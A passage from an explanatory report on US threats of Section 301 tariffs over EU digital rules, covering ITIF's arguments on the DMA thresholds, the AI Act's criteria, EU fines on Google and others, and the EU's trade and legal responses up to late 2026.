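USTR does not seem to have followed up on Trump's announcement. It issued press releases when it opened cases on overcapacity, forced labour, Vietnam and German drug prices in 2026, but it announced no case on EU digital rules in its releases from 24 July to 19 November. A web and news search on 6 December 2026, which did not cover the Federal Register's site, found no notice of one either. The Congressional Research Service's list of cases, which runs to October, does not include one.

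The delay is unusual for a case the president has ordered. On 9 July 2025, Trump wrote to Brazil's president that he was directing Greer to "immediately initiate" a Section 301 investigation, and USTR opened it six days later. More than four months have passed since he promised an investigation of the EU. USTR may still be preparing the case, or the administration may prefer to keep threatening one while talks continue.

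In October, Politico reported that the United States had renewed its warning that tariffs on European steel and a range of other goods would stay unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA. Penfrat (2026), a digital rights campaigner, quoted the report in a post on 22 October. Two people familiar with the matter told Politico that the Commission had passed the message to EU governments at a meeting the week before. The Commission declined to comment.

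The US condition had changed little since Lutnick's visit to Brussels, except that the October report was about enforcement, which the Commission could soften without changing the law. On 1 December, Euronews' *EU-US trade deal under pressure as steel tariffs hit 50%* (2026) reported that duties on steel and aluminium were still as high as 50%.

### The Section 301 cases that do cover the EU

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Trump had exceeded his powers by imposing tariffs on most of the world in 2025. He replaced them with a temporary 10% surcharge on nearly all imports, according to the law firm Dorsey (2026). Section 301 offered a more lasting replacement, and in March USTR opened two large sets of cases that included the EU.

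The first of these Section 301 investigations to produce tariffs examined whether the EU and 59 countries had failed to keep out goods made with forced labour. USTR announced the tariffs on 23 July 2026, the day of the Google fine. The new rates of 10% to 12.5% took effect just after midnight, 冯 reported, a few hours before Trump announced the digital investigation. The EU faced a new Section 301 tariff and the threat of another on the same day, but only the threatened tariff concerned technology companies.

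On 11 March USTR opened its other set of cases, against 16 economies that in its view manufacture more than the market can absorb, including the EU, China, Japan and South Korea. USTR (2026) gave large or persistent trade surpluses and underused factories as signs of this overcapacity in its notice. In November USTR (2026) determined that the practices of 14 of the 16 were unreasonable and burdened or restricted US commerce.

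USTR proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods and up to 20% on Chinese goods, with comments due on 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). The EU rate matches the ceiling that the Turnberry agreement set for most EU exports. USTR's finding is about factories rather than digital platforms, but the administration could still offer to lower the new tariff in return for digital concessions, as it has with steel tariffs.

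Some American threats to the Turnberry truce concern issues other than digital rules. On 26 October, Greer warned that a €3 billion loan from the EU's investment bank to the aircraft maker Airbus could endanger the truce, according to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026).

Yan Guangpu, a trade consultant interviewed by 冯, thinks the United States is turning Section 301 from a tool for trade disputes into a broader means of economic retaliation. The range of subjects supports that view, since only the case against Brazil was expressly about digital trade, out of six cases or sets of cases that USTR opened between January 2025 and October 2026.

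### Brazil and South Korea

In the Brazilian case, USTR investigated digital trade and electronic payments along with Brazil's preferential tariffs, enforcement of anti-corruption laws, intellectual property protection, ethanol market and illegal deforestation. NetChoice cited Brazil's AI rules when it supported the case, but USTR did not include AI in its summary of the case's scope.

USTR determined on 1 June 2026 that Brazil's practices were unreasonable. On 15 July, exactly a year after it opened the case, it took what it described as a "bold tariff action". In November it asked for comments on changes to the measure.

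The Brazil case shows that this administration is willing to impose tariffs over digital trade complaints. It is less useful for predicting the outcome of a case about the DMA alone, because the administration also imposed the tariffs on Brazil over issues such as ethanol and deforestation.

South Korea received warnings similar to the EU's. According to the advocacy site Daily Torch (2026), American officials said repeatedly in December 2025 that they might open a Section 301 case if the country pursued legislation harmful to American technology companies. Separately, USTR received a petition about South Korea's treatment of the online retailer Coupang.

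In May 2026 USTR still listed the Coupang matter as a petition, with no opening date. Under the 45-day limit, USTR had to accept or reject it by late June at the latest, unless the petitioners withdrew it. USTR had announced no Coupang case by 19 November.

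## How has Europe answered, and do its rules single out American firms?

The EU has agreed to discuss its digital rules with Washington, but it has not withdrawn them and has continued to fine American companies. The DMA, the DSA and the AI Act all apply to companies from any country. American critics argue that their criteria pick out American companies anyway, which is a stronger argument against the DMA than against the AI Act.

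### The DMA's thresholds

The DMA covers ten types of "core platform service", including search engines, app stores and social networks. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if:

- its EU turnover was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or its average market value was at least €75 billion in the last one;
- it provides the same core platform service in at least three EU countries;
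- that service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

A company can still argue that a service above these numbers is not an important gateway to customers. LexBlog reported that Google's Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook and Samsung's web browser avoided the rules this way in 2023.

In May 2026 the European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* listed 23 designated services run by seven gatekeepers: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance (TikTok's Chinese parent), Meta and Microsoft. CCIA counts six of the seven as American. ITIF counts five, because it treats Booking.com as European based on its Amsterdam headquarters, but the parent company, Booking Holdings, is based in Connecticut. American companies run 21 of the 23 services by ITIF's count, or all but TikTok if Booking is counted as American.

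### ITIF's case and the Commission's reply

ITIF made the most detailed argument for a Section 301 case against the DMA in June 2026. It accepts that the text names no American company and does not discriminate openly, but argues that the EU set the thresholds to produce a discriminatory result. Its main evidence is a remark by Andreas Schwab, the German member who led the European Parliament's work on the law, that the DMA should focus on "the top five" companies and should not include a European one just to "appease the U.S." ITIF also says the committee report he drafted proposed threshold changes that would keep American companies in and most European competitors out.

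ITIF rejects the expected defence that the DMA is about market power, which American companies happen to have, because the law's thresholds measure size rather than power over a particular market. The equivalent British law requires the regulator to show that a company has "substantial and entrenched market power" before imposing conduct rules on it. A European company that dominates a national market can escape the DMA because its total revenue or user count is too small.

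The Commission replies that the thresholds apply whatever a company's nationality, and the DMA states that it applies to gatekeepers wherever they are established. Neutral wording does not settle whether the rules discriminate by design. USTR found in 2019 that France's digital services tax discriminated against American companies even though its thresholds were also worded neutrally.

Schwab's remark is good evidence of what one influential negotiator wanted, but weaker evidence of what the EU intended, because the Commission and the member states also shaped the law. The Commission first proposed thresholds of €6.5 billion in turnover and €65 billion in market value, while the Parliament wanted €8 billion and €80 billion. The final thresholds were higher than the Commission's proposal, as ITIF's argument would predict, but lower than the Parliament's.

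ITIF says that two European companies, Spotify and SAP, escape the DMA because they are not large enough, but these examples are also less clear than they look. SAP, which sells business software, has been worth more than €75 billion for years, so the financial test does not exclude it. Music streaming is not one of the ten core platform services, so Spotify's main business would escape at any size. A critic of the DMA might do better to ask why the EU chose those ten services than to attack the revenue figures.

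Few European technology companies are close in size to the American gatekeepers. ITIF itself quotes a finding from the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European. Lower thresholds would bring in more European companies and make the law look fairer, but they would not remove any of Google's or Apple's duties, and the associations want lighter rules more than they want the law to cover more companies.

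USTR could act without settling the question of intent, because Section 301 lets it find the DMA "unreasonable" instead of discriminatory, as long as the law burdens US commerce. As evidence of a burden, ITIF cites the 590,000 working hours that Meta had spent on compliance by March 2024, equal to about 300 people working for a year. ITIF also cites a report that Google assigned 3,000 people for two years to a single provision. These figures come from an industry that wants the law changed, but few people would dispute that compliance is expensive.

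In June, ITIF still wanted talks first. It recommended keeping any Section 301 case separate from the administration's efforts to replace its lost tariffs, and acknowledged that Europeans see Section 301 as coercive and contrary to WTO rules. When Trump announced an investigation the next month, ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301 to Counter the EU* (2026) supported him, arguing that the EU had kept imposing "resource-extractive fines" despite American warnings.

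### The AI Act is harder to call discriminatory

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply when a developer offers a model in the EU that can perform a wide range of tasks, regardless of the developer's revenue, market value or number of users. Further safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that level if its capabilities are comparable.

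These criteria apply equally to the French developer Mistral, OpenAI and Google, and each has further safety duties for any model above the threshold. The law exempts developers of freely available open models from some documentation duties, unless the models pose systemic risk. This exemption helps Mistral as well as American and Chinese companies that release open models.

American companies still carry much of the AI Act's burden because they build most of the leading models. ITIF cites a count of notable AI models in 2024 that found 40 from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe. The American share is 69%, almost the same as the 71% of DMA gatekeepers that ITIF counts as American. If a high American share were enough to prove discrimination, the case against the AI Act would be about as strong as the case against the DMA. But the case against the AI Act lacks evidence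 like Schwab's remark, or a group of similar European products that the Act's criteria leave out.

The associations could still argue that the AI Act is unreasonable, for example because it demands too much paperwork for the risk involved. They have a more specific complaint about AI under the DMA. The Commission is using the DMA to make Google open parts of Android to rivals, and ITIF objects that this extends to AI, which it considers well outside the services the Commission designated. But those rivals could include American AI developers such as OpenAI, so the measure might help some American companies at the expense of another.

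### Talks, but no change to the laws

European officials have consistently described the digital rules as a sovereign matter. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, called Lutnick's offer on steel tariffs blackmail. According to ITIF, she also said the DMA was not a "bargaining chip" and ruled out softening it to meet American concerns.

Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, was more conciliatory in April 2026. After several days of talks in Washington that left the steel tariffs unchanged, he proposed a "digital dialogue" about shared concerns, such as children's safety online and fair competition. But he said in Corlin and Tadeo's *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US* that the EU could not concede "anything that concerns our legislation". He found the Americans uninterested in a formal structure like the Trade and Technology Council, which the Biden administration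 and the EU had used for such discussions.

Greer hoped for "outcomes" from the dialogue, while Commission officials saw it as a way to explain their decisions and avoid public quarrels, according to *Google fine ‘creates uncertainty’ for EU-US trade deal, US Trade Representative says* (2026), a Euronews article. The officials took it for granted that Washington would lobby for its own companies.

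The Commission's tone hardened in June, when Trump threatened 100% tariffs over digital services taxes. A spokesperson said the EU and its members had the right to regulate economic activity on their territory and would respond quickly and firmly to unilateral measures, 惠 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *欧盟回应特朗普关税威胁*. French President Emmanuel Macron said France would not give up its tax under American threats.

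On 24 July, the day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation, the Commission softened its tone again. Its chief spokesperson, Paula Pinho, welcomed "a call for dialogue" and said the EU would preserve its regulatory "autonomy" (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*). She was probably responding to Greer's statement the day before, which had left room for talks, rather than to Trump's post. Bernd Lange, who chairs the Parliament's trade committee, expected further American action and feared escalation. The EU also chose not to retaliate against the new forced-labour tariffs, because they stayed within the 15% ceiling of the Turnberry agreement.

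In November, USTR proposed tariffs over manufacturing overcapacity, and the Commission's main concern was again the 15% ceiling. The Commission rejected the finding and told Washington to respect the limit, as Gaveas (2026) reported in *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ*.

### Parliament's conditions on the trade deal

Under the Turnberry agreement, the EU promised to abolish its duties on American industrial goods, which required a new EU law. The European Parliament used its power over that law to add conditions. Its trade committee postponed its vote twice, in January 2026 after Trump's trade threats over Greenland and in February after the US Supreme Court struck down his 2025 tariffs. The Parliament's *Agreement reached to put EU-US trade on a more stable footing* attributes the delays to these two events, neither of which was a digital dispute.

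In March the Parliament voted for strict terms. American exporters would have received the lower duties only once the United States had kept its own promises, including one to cut tariffs to 15% or less on certain goods containing steel and aluminium. The concessions would have expired in March 2028.

The final version, which the Parliament approved in June, is milder. The lower duties last until the end of 2029 and take effect without the United States having to act first. But the Commission may suspend them, wholly or partly, if the United States breaks the joint statement, restricts European companies' access to its market or discriminates against them, according to the European Parliament's *Adjustment of customs duties and opening of tariff quotas* (2026). EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026) reported that the member states gave their approval on 25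 June.

These conditions do not mention the DMA or the DSA, but a Section 301 tariff on European goods could well trigger them, especially if it took the total rate above 15%. Fees aimed only at European software companies, like those USTR threatened in December 2025, might count as discrimination.

One condition concerns the tariffs that Washington has tied to the DMA. The Commission may, but need not, restore duties on certain American iron, steel and aluminium products if the United States still charges more than 15% on "derivatives" (goods made with steel or aluminium) on 31 December 2026. The United States therefore risks losing some access to the European market if it keeps those tariffs high to press for softer DMA enforcement.

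### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU has a stronger legal tool, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or one of its members adopt, change or drop a policy. An American offer to lower steel tariffs in return for weaker DMA enforcement could fit that description, and so could a 100% tariff meant to stop a digital services tax.

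The process is deliberately slow. The Commission investigates, and the member states then decide whether coercion exists by qualified majority, which normally means at least 15 of the 27 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. No single government can therefore trigger or block the instrument. The EU must then seek a settlement. If talks fail, it can impose tariffs, restrict foreign services and investment, limit access to public contracts or suspend some intellectual property rights. Of these measures, restrictions on services would matter most to American technology companies.

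Macron called for using the instrument in January 2026, but that was over Trump's tariff threats about Greenland, which Trump soon withdrew. The Commission did not invoke it in its reported replies to the digital threats of June and July. Doing so would have meant formally treating the United States as a coercive power while the EU was still trying to save the Turnberry agreement.

### The fines continued

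The Commission's conduct is better evidence of its position than its statements. These are its main fines on American platforms since April 2025:

| Date | Company | Law | Fine | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple | DMA | €500 million | Stopped app developers from steering users to offers outside its store |
| April 2025 | Meta | DMA | €200 million | Gave users too little choice in its "consent or pay" model |
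| September 2025 | Google | Antitrust rules | €2.95 billion | Abused its position in online advertising |
| December 2025 | X | DSA | €120 million | Misled users with its blue check marks, among other breaches |
| July 2026 | Google | DMA | €460 million | Favoured its own services in search results |
| July 2026 | Google | DMA | €430 million | Restricted steering by app developers on Google Play |

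The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 despite fears within the EU of a clash with Trump, according to the Financial Times' *Donald Trump threatens retaliatory tariffs after EU hits Google with €2.95bn fine*. In July 2026, it fined Google another €890 million two days after news of the 25 Republican lawmakers' letter. That total covers separate decisions on search and the app store, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

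Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026) reported that the Commission also ordered Google to change how it ranks rivals and runs its store. Google had 60 days to comply or face periodic penalties, according to PPC Land's *EU fines Google 890 million euros and gives it 60 days* (2026). These orders could cost Google more than the fine. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the DMA forced the company to remove search features such as instant hotel and flight prices. Ribera argued that the best products should win on merit, not because they belong to the search engine's owner.

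As of July 2026, the EU had imposed all €1.59 billion of its DMA fines on American companies and none on ByteDance or Booking. That supports the American complaint about who bears the cost, although it does not show that Apple, Meta or Google obeyed the law. The fines are also far below the legal maximum. Alphabet's July fine of about $1 billion was roughly a quarter of 1% of its 2025 revenue of more than $400 billion, compared with a limit of 10%.

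The Commission does penalise Chinese companies under its other rules. It fined AliExpress €550 million three days before the Google decision, presumably under the DSA, since AliExpress is not a DMA gatekeeper. According to the Euronews article, the Commission has alternated between American and Chinese targets to show that it does not single out the United States, and it warned American officials that the Google investigation was about to end. The alternation shows that American companies are not the only ones fined, but it also suggests that the Commission considers nationality when it times its decisions.

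Companies can challenge the fines in the EU's courts and sometimes win. ITIF counts more than €11 billion in antitrust fines on Google over four cases. The EU's General Court annulled one of those fines, worth €1.49 billion, in 2024. Hallam reported that EU judges recently upheld another, of more than $4 billion, after almost eight years of proceedings.

### The delay to the AI Act

Europe has retreated most clearly on the AI Act, the digital law that Washington has threatened least. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. One part would delay the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission wanted the start to depend on when technical standards became available, with final deadlines of 2 December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants and 2 August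 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to make those two dates the fixed start dates.

The delay did not cover the basic duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. It therefore gives American companies that sell high-risk systems more time to comply, but does little for OpenAI or Google as model developers.

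The timing partly supports the idea that American pressure was responsible. The Commission published the proposal on 19 November, five days before Greer and Lutnick arrived in Brussels, and the associations and USTR had criticised the AI Act earlier that year.

But the EU had strong reasons of its own. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, so companies would have faced legal duties without agreed ways to meet them. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Draghi report had called for fewer regulatory barriers to innovation as early as September 2024, before Trump's re-election.

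The choice of which law to delay also suggests European motives. A concession to Washington would likely have begun with the DMA, one of its main grievances. The Draghi report, as ITIF complains, called for "strong enforcement" of the DMA while urging lighter regulation elsewhere. The EU's actions over the next two years were much closer to Draghi's advice than to the American demands. American pressure may have made the delay easier to agree on, but the late standards and European companies' complaints would probably have been enough to cause it.
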